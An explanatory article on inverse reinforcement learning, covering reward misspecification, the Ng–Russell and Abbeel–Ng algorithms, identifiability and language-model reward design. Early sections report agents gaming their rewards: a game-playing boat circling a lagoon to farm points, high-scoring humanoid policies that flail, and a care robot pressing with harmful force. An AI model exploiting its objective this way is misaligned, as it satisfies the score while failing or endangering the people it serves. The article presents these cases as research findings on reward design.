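# Inverse reinforcement learning: learning reward functions from demonstrations, and what it costs

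## Why reward functions are hard to write, and the idea of learning them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an expert is trying to achieve from records of what the expert does. It produces a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action so that the recorded behaviour earns the highest total, or nearly the highest. Engineers use the result to train robots and software to pursue the same aims, and economists use closely related methods to predict how people will react to a new tax. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. The early methods were slow because they solved a complete planning problem for every new guess at the reward. This step is known as the inner loop, and much of the later research has focused on reducing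 the computation it requires or removing it.

### A car on the motorway

Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, deriving behaviour from a reward. As an example, a car on a three-lane motorway makes one decision per second. The state is everything that matters for that decision: the car's lane and speed, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The actions are to brake, accelerate, hold steady, or move one lane left or right. The dynamics give the probability of each next state once the car has acted, and they involve chance because other drivers may brake or swerve. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The whole arrangement is called a Markov decision process.

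The reward turns this into a task. Suppose the car earns 1 for each second at a good speed, loses 0.2 for a lane change and loses 100 for a collision. Its aim is to maximise the expected discounted total

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the states and actions in order, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten seconds away weighs about 35% as much as a collision now. With γ = 0.99 it weighs about 90% as much. The best policy follows from the Bellman equation,

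V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

in which V(s) is the best total the car can expect from state s, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. Braking behind a slow lorry loses a little reward this second but leads to states with a higher V than tailgating does. If the dynamics are known, a computer can solve the equation by planning. If they are unknown, reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error: the car acts, receives its reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that paid off. Each such step is one interaction, and a single policy can easily need a million of them, so training usually happens in a simulator.

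The probabilities P describe the world, and a person has to specify what they want in R. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that the reward and the dynamics together determine the value of every state and the optimal policy. A person who picks the numbers 1, 0.2 and 100 is therefore also choosing a way of driving, usually without knowing what it will be.

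### What happens when people write the reward

In that paper, Pieter Abbeel and Ng, then both at Stanford, admitted something the field still repeats: they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs a weight for each of these. The aim is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but nobody knows how to compute happiness from the positions of cars, so engineers tweak the weights until the behaviour looks right. From their own work with robots and conversations in industry, Abbeel and Ng judged this a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning.

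Tweaking a reward function depends on someone noticing the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where it was obvious. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The staff had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of winning the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

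DeepMind (2020) classes the target points as reward shaping, which is extra reward for steps toward a goal, added because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping is safe if the extra reward for moving from state s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential assigned to every state. Without discounting (γ = 1), these rewards sum to zero over any loop, so the agent gains nothing by circling, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave it points on every lap.

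The boat's faulty reward harmed nobody, and a single case doesn't show how common such faults are. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for them in 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including everything they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues. They corresponded with the researchers behind ten of these publications to reconstruct the rewards in full. Thirteen of the 19 used shaping, for example a bonus for staying near the lane centre or a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards that they studied closely came with an argument that the shaping was safe.

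Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares the total reward a car gets for crashing halfway to its destination with the total it gets for staying parked. They could work out both totals for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, and in seven of those nine, crashing earned more reward.

A finer test asks how much risk a reward allows. Let p be the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

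G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. With invented numbers, if parking is worth 0, arriving 10 and crashing −40, then p = 0.8, and an agent gains by driving even if it crashes on almost one trip in five. Knox and colleagues converted each paper's p into kilometres per collision and set it beside accident figures for American drivers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.) A defender can answer that a heavy collision penalty teaches a clumsy beginner never to move. That is a real difficulty, but Knox and colleagues have a reasonable reply: start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving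 improves, so that the final task is the one people actually want.

All eight research groups that explained how they designed such rewards had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with the agent's driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues followed this up in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward this way for a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

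Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most of these rewards worked when food and water lay in adjacent corners and failed when they lay in opposite ones. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These values rank the four states sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so its best plan is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 per step without risking the walk to the food. Most participants (83%) scored how good each state is in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

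The second fault was overfitting, or tuning a reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it works badly with others. Among the 22 participants for whom Booth and colleagues could check, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice when tested with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment with 5,196 candidate rewards, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means an identical order. An hour spent on a toy grid is very different from a real engineering project, but real projects have more than four numbers to set, and most lack the exact measure of success that this experiment had.

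### From Kalman to Russell

OpenAI listed learning from demonstrations as one remedy for the problem with its boat, because most humans would try to finish the race and an agent that learned from them would too. The idea of recovering an objective from behaviour is much older than this example.

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem for systems with linear dynamics, where the next state is Ax + Bu for a state x and a control u. Engineers commonly give such a system a quadratic cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, in which the matrices Q and R set the weights on deviation and effort. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) The policy that minimizes this cost is also linear, u = Kx. Kalman started from K and asked whether any quadratic cost makes it optimal, a problem control theorists call inverse optimal control. According to *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations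 with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), he found a necessary and sufficient condition for such a cost to exist.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces how economists came to the same question. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked on inferring preferences over immediate outcomes in 1976, and Thomas Sargent worked on a version that unfolds over time in 1978, using firms' demand for labour. The motive was prediction. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that a statistical summary of how people behave no longer holds once a government changes the rules, because people adapt their decisions. A forecaster who knows what people want can work out what they will do under the new rules.

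Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent example of this approach, which economists call structural estimation. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has changed so little that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. Researchers therefore used the choices Danish car owners make under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide and leave most citizens better off. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard econometric model of such choices and a widely used form of IRL are the same probabilistic model.

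Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), he wanted to model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are unknown, and he argued that a reward carries over to new situations better than a policy does. He also saw that the problem has no unique answer, since a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal.

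### Why not simply copy the expert?

Abbeel and Ng write that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The case for learning a reward rests on this claim.

Their test problem, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, illustrates succinctness. Rewards depend only on which of 64 large blocks a cell belongs to, so the reward function takes 64 numbers, while a policy needs a choice of action for each of 16,384 cells. Transfer is more important. If rain doubles braking distances, a policy learned on dry roads brakes too late, and nothing in it indicates how to correct the error. The reward (keep moving, avoid collisions) has not changed, and planning with the new dynamics yields earlier braking. However, the learned reward has to be close to the one the expert really follows, because two rewards that explain the same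 behaviour on dry roads may recommend different things in the wet. The claim that rewards transfer therefore holds for true rewards but has to be demonstrated for learned ones.

The alternative is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on demonstrations, or recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions, to train a policy to give the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward, planning or interaction with the environment, and Rawat and Rust note that it doesn't assume the expert acts optimally. Few methods need less computation.

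Its weakness lies in what happens after a mistake. The training data cover the states that the expert visits. If the copied policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts to a position near the verge where the expert never was, so the data contain no example of how to get back, and the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Let a drive last T steps, let the policy err with probability at most ε per step while it is still in familiar states, and suppose that in the worst case every step from the first error onwards costs 1. An error at step t then costs T − t + 1, and the expected loss is at most

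ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. For ε = 0.001 the bound is about 5 for a drive of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this quadratic form in 2010. If the car could recover from each slip at once, the figures would be only 0.1 and 0.2. The quadratic growth is a worst case, and on tasks where small errors correct themselves cloning may do perfectly well. With a learned reward, the car can work out what to do near the verge even though no expert showed it, because a state with no demonstration still has a value. That ability is what IRL buys with its extra computation, and it still needs known dynamics or a simulator to work the answer out in.

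### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions, so a reader may reasonably ask why anyone should infer them from behaviour. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated the tweaking that Abbeel and Ng complained about. It gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and the model writes a batch of reward functions in Python. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on each. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task, gives the model statistics on how each term of that reward changed during training, and asks for improved versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) documents a run in which the model wrote eight rewards for making a robot arm press a button. After a million interactions each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst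 never succeeded. All eight programs ran without error, so the differences between them showed only after training.

Newer systems use more elaborate searches. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one, and RF-Agent (2025) explores a tree of revisions. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms in a pool and recombines them. Across 17 tasks, it beat earlier systems by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best overall, the others were hard to rank, and only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. The researchers then combined a few simple choices and outperformed all six methods. They also report that rewards from such systems typically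 far surpass human-written ones. These results are a strong answer to the problem Booth and colleagues documented, because they leave little reason to tune weights by hand where a simulator and a measure of success exist.

The second condition is harder to meet. All these searches look for the reward R that maximises F(π_R), where π_R is the policy that training on R produces and F is a fitness function, supplied from outside the search, that grades policies. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) train simulated cooks to work together in a kitchen game and select candidate rewards only by the game's own task reward, which people had already defined. This is sound practice, and it is easy when success means delivering dishes. For driving, defining F raises the same problem as writing the reward. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a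 measure of good driving should cover, and note that common measures, such as miles per collision, each cover two.

Some systems do without F and have a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, judge frames of the resulting behaviour. A person must then supply a precise task description and a camera view that shows whatever matters. The Anthropic and Edinburgh researchers found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. When two of them rated clips by eye, their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for table-top manipulation, but only at 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots, where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see. They suspect that a model watching the same video would do no better.

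High scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour either. The description had specified the goal but little about how to achieve it. Nine of 67 humanoid policies exceeded 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural, with flailing limbs. The study was small, with only two raters. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

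Demonstrations are one way to show how a task should be done. A recorded drive captures the driver's following distance and patience with slow lorries, even if nobody thought to mention them. Liu and colleagues object that IRL takes substantial human effort and generalises poorly across tasks, and Urgun and Gungor object that good recordings of several experts acting together often cost too much to collect. Both objections carry weight where a trustworthy score exists, but driving has no such score, and recordings of ordinary traffic are easy to get. Using a language model to write the reward doesn't avoid the computation either. Eureka's original configuration runs five rounds of 16 candidates, so it can train up to 80 policies to settle on one reward, much as the early IRL methods solved a new planning problem for each guess.

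## A grid world with a known optimal policy: which rewards explain it

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the easiest version of the problem. The learner knows the finite set of states, the dynamics, and the complete policy of an expert who never makes a mistake. Only the reward is unknown. It depends only on the state, so with N states it is a list of N numbers. A few lines of algebra show exactly which of these lists make the expert's policy optimal.

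### The condition a reward must meet

Let a₁ stand for the expert's action. The expert may go north in one state and east in another, but the names of actions are arbitrary, so relabelling them state by state makes a₁ the expert's choice everywhere. Write R for the column of N rewards, and P_a1 for the N × N table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state when the expert acts there. P_a is the same table for some other action a. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

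V = R + γ P_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R

Here V is the column of values and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1 and equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so each entry is the expected discounted number of times the expert visits one state after starting from another.

By the Bellman equation, the policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays in any state. Someone who deviates in state s still collects R(s), because the reward does not depend on the action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows that R(s) then cancels and leaves only the comparison P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

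(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The inverse turns rewards into long-run values, and the difference between the two tables compares where the two actions lead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) prove a similar condition for rewards that also depend on the action. Their condition has an extra term for the immediate difference in reward.

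Take a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always work. With γ = 0.9, the expert moves from A to B and then stays there. From either state the expert's action leads to B and the other action leads to A, so both rows of P_a1 − P_a are (−1, 1). The inverse has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10): an expert who starts in A spends one step there and a discounted total of nine in B. Hence V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B), and the condition becomes

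V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0

Every reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) fits the policy. For example, R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1 fits, and so does R(A) = −50 and R(B) = −3. Zero in both states also fits, because going to B is then as good as any other choice.

### Choosing one reward

Since zero everywhere fits any expert, Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the candidates. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they looked for a reward that separates the expert's actions clearly from the alternatives and that is small in most states. They wrote both wishes into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

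maximise Σₛ minₐ [ (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R ](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the condition above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The first term adds up the margins, where the margin in a state is how much more value follows the expert's action than the next best action. Doubling a reward doubles every margin, so without the bound R_max the objective could grow without limit. The second term subtracts λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which tends to push many rewards to exactly zero.

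Adding a third state, C, shows how much the chosen reward depends on this rule. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and the expert always goes to B. A reward fits if R(B) is at least as large as R(A) and R(C). With R_max = 1 and λ below 1.5, the program gives B a reward of 1 and the other two states −1. With λ between 1.5 and 3, it gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0. Above 3, the penalty outweighs the margins and the program gives all three states 0.

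The middle answer looks sensible, but it contains a guess. If B closes, the agent has to choose between A and C, and the expert never showed which of them is better. The program rates them equally only because its rule for choosing happens to produce a tie. The two-state world has no such problem. There, any two rewards with R(B) above R(A) differ only by a positive factor and a constant, and neither changes the best policy in a task that never ends. (A constant does matter when a task can end. An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal will hurry, and adding 2 to every step would make it stay away.)

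Later researchers replaced the rule with probabilities. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single choice. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) assume a bell-shaped prior and look for the most probable reward that meets Ng and Russell's inequalities. If that prior peaks at zero, however, the most probable reward is zero everywhere, so whoever sets the prior has to supply the useful information. Maximum entropy IRL, from 2008, instead picks the distribution over behaviour that matches the expert's while assuming as little else as possible.

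### The grid, the car and the first inner loop

Ng and Russell first tested their method on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right one, where the task ends. It can move in four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. The linear program has 25 unknown rewards and 75 inequalities, one for each state and each of the three actions the expert did not choose. Few later methods need nearly as little computation as this one. The program runs once, and it needs no planning because the expert's complete policy is already known.

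The Gradient reproduces the paper's plots, in which a larger λ gives a simpler reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, also reports a reward close to the true one, but gives no error figure. Some distortion is to be expected because going up and going right are equally good on the grid's diagonal, by symmetry. The true reward therefore has no margin there, and an asymmetric one may score better. Choi and Kim found that Ng and Russell's rule can fail when an expert has several optimal policies, and had more success summing the margins over all the alternatives.

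Closeness to the true reward is also a poor test of success. Arora and Doshi point out that rewards that differ in every number can produce the same behaviour, and that a small difference in reward can change the behaviour. Counting how often the learned policy's actions match the expert's is misleading too, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing what the expert's policy and the learned policy each earn under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is possible in a grid world whose designer knows it but not for human drivers.

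The second test was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak engine forces the car to rock back and forth before it can climb a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Position and velocity vary continuously, so a list of rewards, one per state, would never end. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_d φ_d(s)

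with 26 bell-shaped bumps along the car's position as the features φ. The value function is then the same weighted sum of the values each feature would have on its own, so the inequalities remain linear in the weights α. There are infinitely many of them, one set for every state, and the program checks only a sample. The chosen features may also be unable to make the expert optimal, so a violated inequality costs twice its size instead of ruling the reward out, a factor that Ng and Russell picked by judgement. Shaz-5 reports that the result has the structure of the true reward.

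In practice, only recordings of an expert are available, not the complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm estimates the expert's total reward under a candidate reward function by averaging the discounted totals over the recorded trajectories. It starts with one random policy for comparison. A linear program chooses reward weights, each between −1 and 1, that put the expert's total as far above those of the comparison policies as possible. The algorithm then finds the best policy for this new reward, adds it to the comparison set and runs the linear program again. It stops when the difference between the expert's total and the newest policy's is negligible.

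They tried it on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each move covers 0.2 plus some noise and the reward is 1 in one corner. Shaz-5 found the solutions reasonable. The inner loop first appears in the field here, and a run of 20 rounds requires solving 20 control problems. In his lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), Ron Parr of Brown University calls the algorithm neither very practical nor efficient, but an important first step.

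### What more demonstrations can settle

The rewards that fit one policy form a convex region with flat sides, because each inequality cuts the space of rewards along a plane. If two rewards fit, so does any weighted average of them. More demonstrations by the same expert on the same task help determine the policy, but once it is known, they cannot shrink this region.

Potential-based shaping, the safe kind that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each move, supplies a large family of rewards that fit equally well, which is a nuisance for someone who is trying to infer a reward. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In the two-state world, let B's reward be 1 and A's be 0, and choose Φ(A) = 0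 and Φ(B) = 10:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | −9 |

The original reward function gives a positive reward for being in B. The shaped version gives 9 for entering B, 0 for staying there and −9 for leaving. An expert with γ = 0.9 goes to B and stays there under either reward function.

The difference can matter when the world changes. Suppose a learner stores the shaped numbers as rewards for actions, with 9 for "move" in A and −9 for "move" in B. Then the door jams so that the agent can still go from B to A but not from A to B. An agent in B that plans with the stored rewards will leave, losing 9, and then push at the jammed door forever, earning 9 per step. Its discounted total is 72, compared with 0 for staying. Under the original reward, it would have stayed in B. Shaping is safe only if the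 reward depends on the state the agent reaches, and adversarial IRL, introduced in 2018, restricts the form of the reward to address this problem.

Cao and colleagues describe the full set of candidates for an expert who acts with some randomness and prefers better actions more often. Let π(a|s) be the probability that this expert takes action a in state s, and let β measure the randomness. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

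R(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes exactly this policy optimal and makes v its value function. Their counting argument is simple. On a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, a reward of this kind has 100 numbers. The policy determines only 75 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one, and 25 remain free.

A second expert with the same reward and a different discount factor can remove this freedom. In the two-state world, an expert with γ = 0 cares only about the current step. In state A, it has no preference under the original reward because it gets 0 either way, but under the shaped reward it moves at once to collect 9. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics determine that reward up to a constant, as long as the two settings are different enough. On the grid, comparing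 the two experts gives 100 equations for 50 unknown values.

A deadline can serve the same purpose, because an expert's behaviour changes as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that observing one expert can be enough if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the value of the final state. On a grid without random slips, where walking into a wall leaves the agent in place, their theorem requires a horizon of only nine steps. It also assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities at each step, and estimating them takes many recordings.

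In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the learner choose a series of environments and watch the expert solve each one. Each new policy adds inequalities that shrink the region of possible rewards. With well-chosen environments, the learner can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale. The scale remains unknown because doubling all rewards doesn't change a perfect expert's behavior, though it would make a slightly random expert more consistent.

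These theorems are encouraging, but their conditions are demanding. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies cause large errors in the reward. Rain changes the dynamics of motorway driving without any intervention, but nobody can ask a driver to adopt a different discount factor or be certain that two drivers want the same things.

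### Goals or mistakes

Every result so far assumes that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that maps a reward to a policy and captures all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

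At least four pairs of planner and reward match an expert that goes to B and stays. The expert may like B and plan well, or hate B and plan perversely, always choosing the worst option. It may act from pure habit, with a planner that ignores the reward, in which case the reward can be anything, including zero. Or it may look only one step ahead and receive a reward of 1 for each action it actually takes. Watching the expert in other environments doesn't help, since an expert that hates B and plans perversely behaves in every environment exactly like one that likes B and plans well.

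Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in cases of such underdetermination, doesn't help either. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that matches the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it. The pairs with a habit or a one-step planner contain little more than that, so they are among the simplest, whereas a realistic account of human biases takes a much longer program. The perverse pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one, so it is about as simple. The result depends on the programming language, and they concede that someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. They argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but nobody has yet defined "reasonable" precisely.

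If we assume nothing about the planner, then for any policy a machine adopts, some reward fits the human's behaviour and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

One reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann recommend, is to supply the missing assumption. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. Evans and colleagues, whose work they discuss, infer preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. Another reply treats human errors as the best use of limited thinking time, which would narrow the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this is extremely hard to do in practice and assumes that people's goal is evolutionary fitness, which it is not.

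The first reply is good enough for motorway driving. Nobody will dispute the assumption that drivers do not seek collisions, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL can perform well on many well-specified problems. Their argument is strong where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke or may be failing to stop, and we cannot tell which from the purchases alone.

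The learner's assumptions about the expert can also be wrong. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.5 takes one unit of reward now over four units three steps later, because the four units are worth only 0.5 to them now. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is at most 1.37 times the earlier one, when it is actually four times as large. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed such errors in general and found that even mild mistakes about how the expert behaves can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

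### Asking the expert what matters

People can also say what they want. Instructions are behaviour too, so a learner has to assume that speakers mean what they say, but this assumption is easier to accept than most. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to rule out rewards that depend on the wrong things. In its example, a robot arm at MIT carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. If the person guides the arm in a wide curve, the reason might be the laptop, the table, the person's own position or a preference for curved paths.

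The robot's state consists of 19 numbers: the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction, for example "Stay away from the laptop", and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. A neural network then learns a single reward function that takes both the state and the instruction as inputs. It trains on a version of the maximum entropy objective plus a penalty,

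Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s with entry j disturbed) − r(s) |

where r is the learned reward and mⱼ is 1 if entry j of the state is relevant and 0 if not. The penalty grows when random noise in an irrelevant entry changes the reward. Simply deleting the irrelevant entries would be more direct, but then a single error by the language model removes information that the network needs. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a bad mark.

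Instructions are often vague, so a second model (GPT-5) first tries to complete them by comparing the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the command is "Stay away" and the demonstration bends away from the table, the model returns "Stay away from the table". In *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, Shipps (2026) reports Hwang's view that the method suits people who do not want to spell out every detail of a task.

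Hwang and colleagues tested it on simulated people whose preferences combined up to five features, such as distance to the laptop or the tilt of the mug. Each feature could attract, repel or not matter, which gives 242 possible preferences. They measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two unseen trajectories higher. A method that feeds the instruction to the network without any marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations for comparable performance. A method that deletes the irrelevant entries needed up to 33% more demonstrations, and it did poorly when the marks came from the language model instead of the true preference.

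With vague commands, the completed version included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. Completing the commands raised the share of marked entries that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but lowered the share of relevant entries that the model found from 91% to 88%. On new preferences, the full method picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the unmarked method trained on the vague commands. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because Hwang and colleagues generated the completions five times and trained on the most accurate set, which a robot's owner could not identify without knowing the right answers.

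They also recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real arm, which two experts guided by hand. For each new preference, they used the learned reward to choose one path from a fixed test set and measured how far it fell short of the best path in the set. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller than with the unmarked method when a language model supplied the marks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect marks. The reward is therefore usable for choosing among existing paths. Planning new ones is a harder test, because a planner can steer toward states where the learned reward is wrong.

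## Simulated highway driving: one control problem after another

Four years after Ng and Russell's paper, Abbeel and Ng kept the loop of guessing a reward and planning for it, but aimed only for a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own, unknown reward. They no longer tried to recover that reward, because behaviour alone cannot determine it. They called this apprenticeship learning and proved that their loop achieves it in a limited number of rounds. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method.

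### Why matching the expert's totals is enough

Like Ng and Russell in the mountain car problem, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. One feature might equal 1 whenever the car is in the right lane, and another might equal 1 during a collision. An engineer chooses the features, and only the weights are unknown. Since the weights stay the same throughout a drive, they can move outside the sum:

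E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature. With γ = 0.9, a car that always stays in the middle lane has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that lane and 0 for the others. A car that spends two steps in the right lane and then moves to the middle for good has 1.9 for the right lane and 8.1 for the middle. The learner estimates the expert's totals, μ_E, by averaging over recorded drives, which doesn't require knowing the weights.

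Suppose the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for every permitted choice of w,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has a length of at most 1. The policy therefore does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, even though the learner never finds out which reward that is. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe this as preparing for the worst case, because the distance between the two vectors equals the largest gap that any weights of length 1 could produce.

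The argument holds even if the expert isn't optimal, but it requires the right features. If the true reward also depends on something the engineer left out, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest amount of reward that the features miss.

### The algorithm

The max-margin version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every earlier policy πⱼ.
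3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Run a complete planning or reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s).
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add them to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the inner loop. Step 2 takes little computation because it uses only a few vectors of length k. It treats each policy as a point in k-dimensional space and finds the flat boundary that separates the expert's point from the others by the widest gap. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, solve the same problem, so existing software can do this step.

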